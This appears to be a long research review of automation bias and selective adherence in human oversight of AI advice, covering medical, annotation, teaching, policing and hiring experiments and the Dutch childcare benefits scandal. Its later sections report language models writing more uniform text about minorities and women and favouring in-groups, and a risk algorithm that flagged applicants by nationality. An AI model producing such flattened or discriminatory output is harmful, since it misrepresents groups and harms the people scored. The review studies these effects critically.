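The researchers report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. This rate isn't comparable to the much higher failure rate in the mammography experiment, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that a person keeps when the AI is wrong, uses only the cases in which an AI error could do damage.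 If there were 100 such cases, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 38% of them.

Some of the changes may also have been unrelated to the AI. Experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and an expert who read the same image twice, two weeks apart, might cross the 25% line without any advice. A second unassisted reading would have shown how often that happens.

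### Time pressure

The experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the estimates in each round. Their average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number). There were 19 harmful changes out of 280 in each condition.

*Stuck on Suggestions* nevertheless concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The final estimates were wrong by an average of 19 percentage points in the 19 harmful changes made without a time limit, and by 28 points in the 19 made under time pressure. This is weak evidence, because the errors varied so widely that a difference this large could easily arise by chance among so few cases.

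Relying more on AI under time pressure can also be sensible. The time limit increased the experts' average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone but by only 0.5 points when they had the AI. That difference was not statistically significant either, but it is consistent with a reasonable motive, since people with less time to form their own judgement have more reason to use another source. However, they also have less time to notice when that source is wrong.

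In earlier experiments cited in the pathology paper, time pressure made people rely more on automation in some cases and less in others. In a summary of reviews from 2025, van Zyl writes that automation bias is more common when people must decide quickly, which is more definite than these mixed results support. A ten-second countdown is also unlike the usual pressure in a hospital, where doctors have too many cases and must decide which ones deserve extra time.

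### When correcting the AI takes effort

Annotators label the data that developers use to train and test AI models. To save time, an organisation can have an AI suggest the labels and ask annotators to correct them. Accepting a suggestion often takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right answer.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept more AI errors when they have to correct the ones they find. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform for paid tasks. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves. When participants marked a statement as wrong, half of them also had to enter the right figure.

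Participants who had to enter the figure rejected fewer statements. They missed more of the AI's errors but also overturned fewer of its correct answers, so their accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept any statement, without making them worse at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An annotator who misses a false emissions figure may do more harm than one who sends a correct figure for a second check.

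The researchers also made the first three statements all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This had no clear effect on how participants responded to the next seven statements. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect. The first result makes it less certain that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment led radiologists to trust the system, although ten good suggestions in one's own profession might be more persuasive than three in an unfamiliar task.

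Participants' attitudes mattered more. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct statements. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group of annotators. But four of the seven statements they scored were wrong, and a general tendency to reject statements improves accuracy when more than half are wrong. A sceptic who was 10 percentage points more likely than other people to reject any statement, right or wrong, would be about 1.4 points more accurate in this experiment but 9 points less accurate with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time. The attitude data also cover fewer than half of the participants, and because attitudes were not assigned, something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

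People can also miss AI errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. Participants caught 82% of apparent typos in figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

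### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

None of these experiments shows whether people defer more to machines than to other people. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and then gave their own mark. The researchers randomly told teachers that the first mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

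The mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, the pupil had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved 8, while in the lenient version the pupil had answered one correctly and deserved 2. A checklist told the teachers which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences such as age and county, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, an increase of 22%, compared with about 14% before adjustment. Most of the error was present with both labels, since teachers also under-corrected harsh marks they thought came from a colleague.

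When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but that estimate is much less precise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, the researchers report that when they analysed the two versions together, the effects differed significantly. If the pattern holds elsewhere, people may be more willing to leave an AI's mistake uncorrected when it disadvantages the person being assessed. An organisation that measured only average deference could miss this difference.

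Goulas and colleagues attribute the result mainly to teachers seeing the AI as competent, which they estimate accounts for about 73% of the effect of the label on harsh marks. This is hard to reconcile with their own survey, in which teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both versions. The difference was smaller when the mark was harsh, which the researchers take as a sign that strictness made the AI seem more competent. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

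An advantage of the design is that only the label changed. It is also artificial, because a teacher marking real work has no checklist that reveals the answer. The checklist made the task easier than ordinary marking, but in an artificial task the teachers also had less at stake and perhaps less reason to do the sum.

### Whether expertise protects

Expertise does not make people immune to automation bias. Very experienced radiologists, pathologists with long careers, and teachers marking schoolwork all accepted some wrong AI outputs in their own fields. Van Zyl also reports that recent reviews found automation bias among highly experienced practitioners.

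Expertise plausibly reduces automation bias. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 points among very experienced readers and 60 points among inexperienced ones. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15, was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance on the AI. Only two pathologists had less than five years' experience, so this figure mostly reflects differences among those with more. Lower reliance is also an improvement only if it comes from rejecting wrong advice, and this measure doesn't separate wrong advice from right.

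The teachers do not fit the pattern, because the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with their teaching experience. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and Goulas and colleagues warn that these early adopters may oversee AI poorly. That warning is tentative because the estimates for several of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

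These results make more sense if expertise protects people mainly by helping them see and interpret evidence that the AI is wrong. The advanced residents had that evidence in writing and knew what it meant, while the very experienced radiologists had to find it in an image. The teachers had a checklist they could all read, so extra years of teaching gave them little advantage. If so, how well someone does the particular task without the system is a better guide to whether they should oversee it than their job title or length of service.

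That ability may also decline as doctors use AI. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 28.4% before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But if AI use caused it, doctors would gradually lose the skill they need to notice what the AI misses.

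### Approval rates for coding agents

Software developers now face a similar task when they use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. An agent may request permission before it changes a file or runs a command, and the developer can approve, alter or refuse the request. The agent's maker can easily count how often developers approve requests unchanged.

Such a count shows how often people intervene and whether they do so less as they gain experience. But like any acceptance rate, it cannot show whether they would notice a harmful request. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a developer who refuses only those 10 has a 99% approval rate, and so does one who refuses 10 harmless requests and approves all the harmful ones.

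The design of the approval screen could also change the rate. If approving takes one key and refusing means writing new instructions, developers may approve more requests of every kind, as the annotators did when they had to enter a correct figure. Developers may also approve a command because they can easily undo it or plan to review the finished code. To find out whether they are checking, a researcher would need to know which requests were harmful. The researcher could plant harmful requests in a safe test environment, or have specialists judge a sample of real requests without seeing the developers' decisions.

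## How students judged a rival university

The experiments on doctors, annotators and teachers measured how people treat advice, regardless of the patient's or pupil's group. Research on group biases is older, and most of it doesn't involve machines. George Quattrone and Edward Jones published one of the best-known experiments in 1980, using students at Princeton and Rutgers, two universities in New Jersey. The researchers expected people to draw stronger conclusions from one person's behaviour when that person belonged to another group.

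### One student's choice

Students at Princeton and Rutgers watched videotapes of young men who appeared to be taking part in psychology experiments. Each man made a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, or whether to listen to classical music or rock. Half the viewers at each university believed the men were Princeton students, and the other half believed they were Rutgers students. After seeing one man's choice, the viewers estimated how many of 100 participants in the same experiment had chosen each option.

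A single estimate does not show whether the viewer generalised. Someone who says that 70 out of 100 Rutgers students chose rock may have believed that before watching the tape. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, repeated the experiment and compared viewers who had seen opposite choices:

Generalisation = estimate for an option after seeing the man choose it − estimate for the same option after seeing him reject it

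Suppose viewers who saw a Rutgers student choose rock over classical music estimate that 70 in 100 Rutgers students would choose rock, while viewers who saw him choose classical estimate 50. The 20-point difference is how much they generalise from one student. A prior belief that Rutgers students like rock would raise both estimates equally, leaving the difference unchanged. If the same viewers' estimates for their own university were 65 and 55, the difference would be 10 points, so they would be generalising half as much to their own group.

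Quattrone and Jones found that viewers generalised more to the other university than to their own. Using students from both universities helped to cancel out any real difference in how varied the two student bodies were.

This result shows only that viewers let one man's choice shift their estimates further when he came from the other university. The usual summary, that members of other groups all seem the same to us, is a much stronger claim. The repeat also gave weaker support than the original. Nisbett and colleagues tested 115 students at the University of Michigan, with Ohio State University as the rival, and about half of them did the original task. The difference was about as large as in the first experiment, but they call it only marginally significant, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. That range fits a one-sided test. On the two-sided test they say they normally use, the reported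 statistic gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. Only Michigan students took part, so they may also have been responding to something particular about Ohio State.

The other students first listed the most common degree subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university they were about to judge. This made them generalise more, mainly when judging Michigan, though the effect did not differ significantly between the two universities. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that the students already thought of Ohio State in these general terms. If this is right, the variety people see in their own group depends partly on what comes to mind, which a few questions can change.

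Generalising from one case can be reasonable. In another of the paper's experiments, 46 students imagined exploring an unfamiliar island. When a single sample of a new element burned with a green flame, the most common answer was that every sample would. They were much more cautious about concluding from one obese man that his whole tribe was obese. Students who explained their answer by saying that people's weight varies estimated on average that 53% of the tribe's men were obese, while the five who thought the tribe was uniform estimated 79%. The students sensibly generalised less when they believed a group was more varied. People who generalise too much about an out-group may therefore be underestimating how varied it is.

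### From one case to a group, and from a vote to its members

Group attribution bias can occur without a rival group. In a 1980 experiment, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people an unflattering account of one welfare recipient. Half also saw figures showing that this person had been on welfare for a typical length of time, while the rest learned that it had been much longer than normal. Both groups formed very negative views of welfare recipients in general, and the figures made almost no difference.

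The second group had a reason to draw a weaker conclusion but hardly did so, though a person who stays on welfare unusually long may be typical in other ways. Similarly, a manager who remembers one bad hire from a college may keep doubting its graduates even after learning that the hire was atypical.

In 1985, Scott Allison and David Messick studied the opposite inference, from a group's decision to its members' views. Participants read about public policies that a leader had imposed without a vote, or that citizens had adopted in a vote with either about 50% or more than 90% of the population taking part. In all three cases, participants inferred that the citizens' views matched the policy, even though a leader's decision is weak evidence of what citizens want.

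In later experiments by Allison and his colleagues, this bias was stronger when the other group seemed hostile, uniform or unlike the participants' own. The bias tended to disappear when participants judged their own group. They attributed their own group's decisions to the rules it had to follow, and another group's decisions to what its members wanted. Out-group homogeneity may contribute to this, because someone who assumes that all members want the same thing has little reason to ask how they reached a decision.

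### Favouring an arbitrary group

In-group favouritism can appear even when membership means almost nothing. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by, for example, whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself anything.

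The boys tended to give more to members of their own group. One set of options ran from 19 points for the in-group boy and 25 for the out-group boy, through 13 each, to 7 for the in-group boy and 1 for the out-group boy. A boy who wanted his own group to earn as much as possible would choose the first option. The boys leaned towards options that put their own group ahead, even though this reduced what its members earned.

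These became known as minimal-group experiments. The boys had no history of conflict with the other group and no stereotype of it, so favouritism does not depend on either. It also does not depend on seeing the other group as uniform, so an overseer could recognise every applicant as an individual and still give members of one group more benefit of the doubt.

### How large the effects are

The average effects are modest. In a 2014 meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found in-group favouritism of *d* = 0.32, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people's cooperation with in-group and out-group members.

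*Perceptions of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (1989), a meta-analysis by Mullen and Hu, found a small but statistically significant out-group homogeneity effect. People placed other groups slightly towards the "alike" end of the scale and their own group very slightly towards the "varied" end. The difference was largest for real, lasting groups and smallest for groups that researchers created in the laboratory.

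Results also depend on which question researchers ask. They may ask people to mark the range that contains half of a group's members, estimate how many members fit a stereotype, or rate how alike the members are overall. Devos, Comby and Deschamps (1996), in *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability*, report that judgements of range and stereotype fit appear to be unrelated. A study that uses only one of these questions could therefore miss a difference that another would reveal. Trouble telling apart faces from other racial groups is a separate effect, because it concerns memory for individuals.

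Devos and colleagues list more than 40 studies, in which out-group homogeneity appears more often than its opposite. But they left out studies that found no difference between the two groups, so a count from their list would make the effect look more reliable than it is. Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) report more than 200 studies on perceived variability, and note that the same person can see the same group as more or less varied depending on which ideas are prominent at the time.

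### When people see their own group as more uniform

Members of small groups can show the reverse effect. In 1987, Rupert Brown and Bernd Simon divided 192 schoolchildren into groups of varying size, supposedly by their answers in a perceptual task but actually at random. Children in a minority saw their own group as more uniform than the other, while children in the larger groups tended to see the other group as more uniform. Children who belonged to neither group did not consistently see small groups as more uniform, so size alone does not explain the result.

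Devos and colleagues also list studies of real groups with a similar reversal:

| Who judged | Which group they saw as more alike |
|---|---|
| 23 male academics | Female academics |
| 14 female academics | Female academics |
| 182 American students | Chinese people |
| 182 Chinese students | Chinese people |
| 62 straight men | Gay men |
| 62 gay men | Gay men, on some traits |

In each of these pairs, both sides picked the same group. The results could therefore reflect a shared stereotype or a real difference between the groups, and neither explanation requires the smaller or less powerful group to see itself in a special way. A real difference is possible, since Guinote et al. (2002) had high-power and low-power groups interact and concluded that members of high-power groups varied more in their behavior. The experiment with schoolchildren is better evidence of a true reversal because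 random groups should not differ in this way.

The results for gay and straight men also depended on what the researchers asked. When asked how alike each group's members were overall, both groups saw the other as more uniform.

### Why other groups seem more alike

The most obvious explanation is that people know fewer members of other groups. Suppose 70% of the people in each of two groups are talkative and the rest are quiet. If someone knows only three members of one group, there is a 37% chance that all three are talkative or all three are quiet. If they know 20 members of the other group, the chance that all 20 are alike is less than 0.1%. Limited contact could therefore make a group seem uniform even to someone who has no prejudice against it.

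Patricia Linville and her colleagues tested this idea by comparing pairs of groups that differed in how well they knew each other. Young and elderly people each saw the other age group as more uniform. Male and female students, who presumably know the other sex almost as well as their own, showed little of this tendency. However, Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart had found that male and female students did hold a more stereotyped view of the other sex. Better support comes from Bangladesh, where Hindus and Muslims who had more contact with the other group also saw it as more varied. But people who already saw the other group as varied may have been more willing to meet its members.

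Another possibility is that people use information about the two groups differently. In a model by Charles Judd and Park, people store a general impression of a group and memories of particular members. They rely on the general impression to judge an out-group, but they also recall individuals, especially themselves, when they judge their own group. This could make the out-group seem more homogeneous even when people know as much about one group as the other.

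A study of 53 firefighters and 43 funeral workers fits this account. They saw their own profession as more varied when they included themselves than when they didn't. But even when they left themselves out, they saw it as more varied than the other profession, so the self is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, people thought aloud while judging an in-group and an out-group. They mentioned themselves more often when judging the in-group, as the model predicts, but they mentioned other individuals more often when judging the out-group, which contradicts the model.

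Park, Judd and a colleague later proposed that people see more subgroups in their own group than in other groups. Business and engineering students each named more kinds of student in their own field than in the other. Students with a larger difference showed a stronger out-group homogeneity effect. Asking people to think about a group's subgroups first made them see the group as more varied. This is the most practical of these findings, since an organisation could ask its reviewers to do the same. It may not change their decisions, though, because the experiment measured only how varied the group seemed.

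Neither contact nor memory easily explains why children randomly placed in a minority saw their own group as more uniform. Simon and Brown argued that being in a minority threatens people's self-esteem, and that they respond by emphasizing their group's unity. Supporters of the British Labour Party also saw their own group as more united than Conservatives, but only on political issues. They saw it as more varied in personality. A party benefits from appearing united on policy, and its members can still think of themselves as individuals.

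How strongly people identify with their group also affects how similar they think its members are. *Perceived variability as a function of group status and identification* (1995) describes an experiment in which students received false feedback that their group was less intelligent than another. Those who identified weakly with the group saw its members as less similar to one another than strong identifiers did. Emphasising variety within the group let them distance themselves from an unflattering label.

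These explanations can all be partly right. Contact best explains why the effect is strongest in real, lasting groups, and motivation best explains why it reverses. If the contact explanation is right, overseers who see only a file and an AI's score are most at risk when they know few people from the applicant's group.

### Uniform groups in AI-written text

Language models can also portray some groups as more uniform than others, which researchers call homogeneity bias. Messi Lee and his colleagues presented one of the main studies of this bias at a 2024 conference. They asked ChatGPT to write stories, biographies and self-introductions about people of different races and genders, according to Lee's blog post, *Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*. They then used software to measure how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

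ChatGPT's texts about racial and ethnic minorities were more alike than those about White Americans, and its texts about women were more alike than those about men. The difference remained when the researchers asked for diverse, non-stereotypical stories. ChatGPT also wrote about hardship more often for some groups, but this did not fully explain the result, since a difference remained among texts on the same theme.

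Lee compares this pattern to out-group homogeneity. The comparison is loose, because that bias depends on which group the judge belongs to, and ChatGPT does not belong to a race or gender. The result looks more like the findings of the studies in which both groups saw the lower-status group as more uniform. Lee attributes the pattern to the human writing the model learned from, which is plausible, but these comparisons of ChatGPT's output do not test that explanation.

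*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared answers from four models with those of human participants. The researchers asked the models to answer as members of particular identity groups would. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five multiple-choice options across 100 responses. These results show a general loss of variety, but do not by themselves show that models flatten minorities more than other groups. The researchers argue that the harm is greater for marginalised groups because others have long portrayed them as one-dimensional.

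Models can also reduce variety through erasure, in which a model asked to describe an unspecified person mostly describes members of the majority. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of models' output, distinguishes this from stereotyping. Models can reproduce favouritism too. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) asked 56 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the basic models, and some further trained to follow instructions, associated "we" with positive statements and outsiders with negative ones.

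The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies are now several generations old, so newer ones may show these patterns to a different degree. More importantly, the studies measured the text, not its effect on readers. No known study has tested whether people who read such text come to see the groups as less diverse. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, warns only that uniform descriptions may have this effect and strengthen stereotypes.

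A 1993 experiment by Yoshihisa and Emiko Kashima makes the possibility more credible. They gave people information about four members of an invented group. People thought the members were less varied when they read about more similarities, and more varied when they read about more differences. The effect was clearer for the four members than for the group as a whole, so reading several similar descriptions might not greatly change someone's view of a large, familiar group.

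Researchers could test this directly by giving recruiters summaries of the same job applicants, written either by a model or by people, and then revealing how one applicant performed in an interview. If recruiters who read the model's summaries changed their expectations of that applicant's group more than those who read the human-written ones, the model's text would have led them to generalise in the way Quattrone and Jones measured with their videotapes.

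## Dutch citizens and civil servants given predictions about teachers

Quattrone and Jones measured what students believed about a rival university, but an overseer has to make a decision about a particular person. Beliefs about a group would affect such decisions if overseers showed selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a group stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands, which they published in 2023.

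### The three experiments

The participants made a staffing decision about schoolteachers. They saw a prediction of how well the teachers would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it, so anyone who followed the prediction had to disregard that evidence.

The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that an equivalent prediction came from a human expert. In the second and third experiments, they also varied whether the teacher with the unfavourable prediction belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

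| | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Study 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| Study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Unlike the Greek teachers who saw harsh marks, participants did not defer *more* to a machine, but they could still have deferred too much to both sources.

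All three experiments could also have missed a difference of two or three percentage points. If participants are split evenly between the two sources and about half of them follow the advice, the margin of error for the difference is around 8 points with a sample of 605 and around 5 with a sample of 1,345. A large difference is unlikely, though, because all three experiments had the same result.

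In study 2, participants were more likely to follow the unfavourable prediction when the teacher belonged to the minority. *Michael is better than Mehmet* points out that this is a particular problem if the algorithm is itself biased against that minority. The overseer would be more likely to let through the algorithm's mistakes about the minority than its mistakes about other people. If developers later trained the algorithm on those decisions, its bias could grow.

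However, the pattern in study 2 did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human expert. This result gives an organisation no reason to expect that replacing its algorithm with a consultant would solve the problem.

### Telling selective adherence apart from other biases

A school principal might receive a low prediction for a teacher whose classroom reports are excellent. Following the prediction and disregarding the reports would be automation bias. Accepting the prediction because the principal already thought the teacher was weak would be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Accepting it when the principal would have questioned the same prediction about a teacher from another ethnic group would be selective adherence.

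Selective adherence is a special case of confirmation bias in which the existing belief is about a group rather than an individual. A belief about a teacher's ethnic group is a very poor guide to how well that teacher teaches, whereas a belief about the individual may rest on evidence, such as years of watching them teach.

Selective adherence is harder to separate from plain discrimination. Suppose that, without a prediction, 30% of participants would decide against a minority teacher and 20% against an otherwise identical teacher from the majority. If an unfavourable prediction raised these figures to 45% and 35%, the minority teacher would still do worse by 10 points, but the prediction would have added 15 points for both teachers, so participants would not have followed it selectively. If the figures rose to 50% and 35%, the prediction would have added 20 points for the minority teacher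 and 15 for the other, and the extra 5 points would be selective adherence.

Measuring those 5 points requires a group that decides without advice, because comparing minority and majority teachers who all received an unfavourable prediction shows only the total gap. The harm to the teacher is the same whether it comes from selective adherence or from discrimination that exists without the prediction, but the remedy may differ. Withdrawing the prediction would remove the selective adherence but not the discrimination.

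### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment shortly after a national scandal about an algorithm. The Dutch tax authorities had introduced it in 2013 to detect incorrect and possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefit. It scored each application on the risk that it was inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

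The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. Amnesty International says the accusations fell disproportionately on people from ethnic minorities. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Officials checked high-scoring applications by hand, but reportedly had no information about why those applications scored high, which would have made discrimination hard to notice. Even an official who could see the risk factors might have missed some discrimination, because a factor that looks neutral can be a proxy for nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives postal codes as an example.

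Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence. The documented facts are consistent with that but do not establish it, because the system's errors could have harmed non-Dutch applicants more even if officials treated every flag alike. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 5% of honest Dutch applicants and 10% of honest applicants without Dutch nationality, and officials upheld 80% of the flags in both groups. They would have wrongly accused 4% of the first group and 8% of the second.

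To show selective adherence, an investigator would need to know how often officials upheld wrong flags in each group. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 5% of honest Dutch applicants and 10% of honest applicants in the other group. If officials upheld 70% of those flags for Dutch applicants and 90% for the others, they would accuse 3.5% and 9% of honest applicants, making the system's discrimination worse. Without such figures, the scandal is stronger evidence of a discriminatory system and weak human checks than of officials choosing which flags to believe.

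### Why the civil servants showed no such pattern

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and to bias in algorithms. This is a reasonable explanation, because public officials in the scandal had relied on a discriminatory score, and those in the experiment were asked whether they would rely on an unfavourable score for a member of a minority.

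The experiment could not test the explanation directly, because all the civil servants took part after the scandal and were compared with a different set of people in study 2. A better test would remind a random half of civil servants of the scandal before they decide, although a reminder may have little effect on people who already think about it often. Researchers could also check whether the pattern was weakest among officials who had followed the scandal closely, or whether it returned as memories faded. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants.

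Civil servants also differ from the general public in ways unrelated to the scandal. Their work requires them to treat people equally and give reasons for decisions, and they may have been trained to do both. If these requirements or this training explain the result, civil servants would have shown no selective adherence before the scandal either, and officials in countries without such a scandal might do equally well.

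The difference between the two studies could also be partly chance. Study 3 was larger, so it had a better chance of detecting an effect of a given size. But a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in the other do not by themselves show that citizens and civil servants differ. That requires a direct comparison of the two effects. If matching a stereotype raised adherence by 6 percentage points, from about half of participants, among both citizens and civil servants, and each study had two equal groups, the effect would be significant about 44% of the time in study 2 and about 60% of the time in study 3. Nearly one pair of studies in five would then show a significant effect in study 2 but not in study 3, as happened here.

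Some civil servants may also have given the answer they thought was expected. Seeing a minority teacher with a low algorithmic score could easily have reminded them of the scandal that had just brought down the government, and in a survey there was no downside to choosing the answer that looked unprejudiced. The same people might behave differently at work, with a long list of cases and nobody studying their choices.

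This last possibility is the hardest to separate from the explanation that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer, because both depend on the scandal and predict the same survey answers. They differ in their predictions about real decisions. If civil servants had become more careful, they should also have changed how they handle actual cases. An organisation could check this by comparing how often its staff overrule the system for each group.

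Awareness of scrutiny may help, whatever the motive. In a follow-up project, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc set out to test whether making people more accountable before they make a decision reduces selective adherence. Earlier research on pilots is a mixed sign, since holding them accountable made no significant difference to their errors.

### German and Turkish job candidates

The German experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet* tested the same idea with a visibly unfair algorithm. The researchers asked 260 German speakers, most with no experience in human resources, to try out a hiring tool. Participants each assessed eight male applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. The tool showed each man's name, photograph, age and qualifications, along with a score from 0 to 100% that they could change with a slider.

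Five of the eight applicants for each job appeared to be German and two appeared to have a Turkish background. The researchers built the profiles in pairs with equal qualifications. In the fair version, the two men in a pair had almost the same score. In the biased version, Turkish applicants scored 10% lower than the Germans they were paired with, and none reached the final selection of two.

Participants made more changes to the scores in the biased version, though which version they saw accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in how much they changed the scores. Across the whole sample, they tended to raise the Turkish applicants' scores and lower the Germans'. This conflicts with the result of study 2 in the Netherlands. One possible reason is that showing an equally qualified German on the same screen made the unfairness easier to see. Another is that people who recognized the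 experiment's purpose wanted to look fair.

The corrections were not very precise. The size of the changes differed significantly between the two versions for five of the eight applicants, and only one of those five was Turkish. Many participants may have sensed that something was wrong with the scores without working out what.

The participants' answers afterwards support this. When the researchers asked whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, 54 of the 130 people who had seen the biased version said yes (about 42%), as did 15 of the 130 who had seen the fair version (about 12%). The real bias therefore raised the share of people who reported bias by only 30 percentage points. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report bias, but those who were dissatisfied with the final selection were more likely to do so.

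An overseer could therefore correct several unfair scores one at a time and never tell anyone that the system discriminates. The applicants in those cases would benefit, but the organisation would keep using the system, and the next overseer might not make the same corrections.

The researchers also looked for selective adherence by comparing participants' attitudes towards Turkish people with how much they changed the scores. Three measures of attitude and two jobs gave six correlations, of which only one was statistically significant. People with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores for the management job more (absolute correlation 0.156, p = 0.012). If attitudes made no difference and the six tests were independent, at least one result this strong would occur about 7% of the time.

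The measure is also poorly suited to the question because it adds up all of a participant's changes, upward or downward, to the scores of both Germans and Turks. Someone who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores even further would count as relying less on a biased algorithm. The p-value is also consistent with a calculation on all 260 participants, half of whom had seen fair scores. A more direct test would check whether, among only the people who saw the biased version, those with negative attitudes were less likely to raise the Turkish applicants' scores.

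There is somewhat better evidence that attitudes affect whether people notice bias. Participants with stronger negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to say that the algorithm had favoured Germans. But this analysis, too, appears to include participants who had seen fair scores and were right to say that it hadn't. The result may partly show that people who dislike a minority are less likely to report discrimination against it, whether or not there is any. Negative feelings also explained only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

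The German results are weak evidence for selective adherence and somewhat stronger evidence that overseers miss a pattern of discrimination. Experienced recruiters might do better, or they might do worse if they have firmer expectations about who suits a job.

### Police officers and escape routes

Ethnicity played no part in the police experiment in *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), so it shows what ordinary confirmation bias might look like. The researchers gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, the robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, the officers had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations on a map. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

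The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location their colleagues would favour. In the robbery scenario, for example, officers expected the suspects to escape in a fast car on the motorway, so the location near the motorway matched their professional judgement. The AI recommended this location to some participants and the other one to the rest. Some participants also received a short explanation of the recommendation.

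| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| AI disagreed with professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the AI more when it agreed with their professional judgement, by an estimated 0.38 points (margin of error 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations had no significant effect, and Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more. That conclusion is too strong, because the margin of error for explanations includes a 0.40-point increase in trust, slightly more than the estimated effect of agreement.

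Among officers who received no explanation, those whose AI agreed with them also had slightly more general trust in technology than those whose AI disagreed. This gap, which was under 0.6 points on the same kind of scale, could account for some of the difference. But Selten and colleagues say the advice itself may have changed how the officers felt about technology.

The researchers also conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already think, but the evidence for this is indirect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, with each extra point of trust associated with about 28% higher odds. The 0.38-point difference in trust would therefore raise the odds by about 10%, which for an undecided officer would increase the chance of following the recommendation by only about two percentage points. Agreement could have a much larger effect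 because an officer who already favours the motorway will go there whatever the AI recommends, but that officer is following their own judgement, not the AI's recommendation.

A group given no recommendation could have shown whether the AI's recommendation changed any decisions. The researchers included such a group but dropped it from the analysis because it did not fit the hypotheses they had registered in advance. The experiment therefore gives little support to their claim that automation bias is less of a risk in frontline police work. Average trust was above the middle of the scale even when the AI disagreed with officers' professional judgement, and some of those officers may have abandoned a sound choice because of the recommendation.

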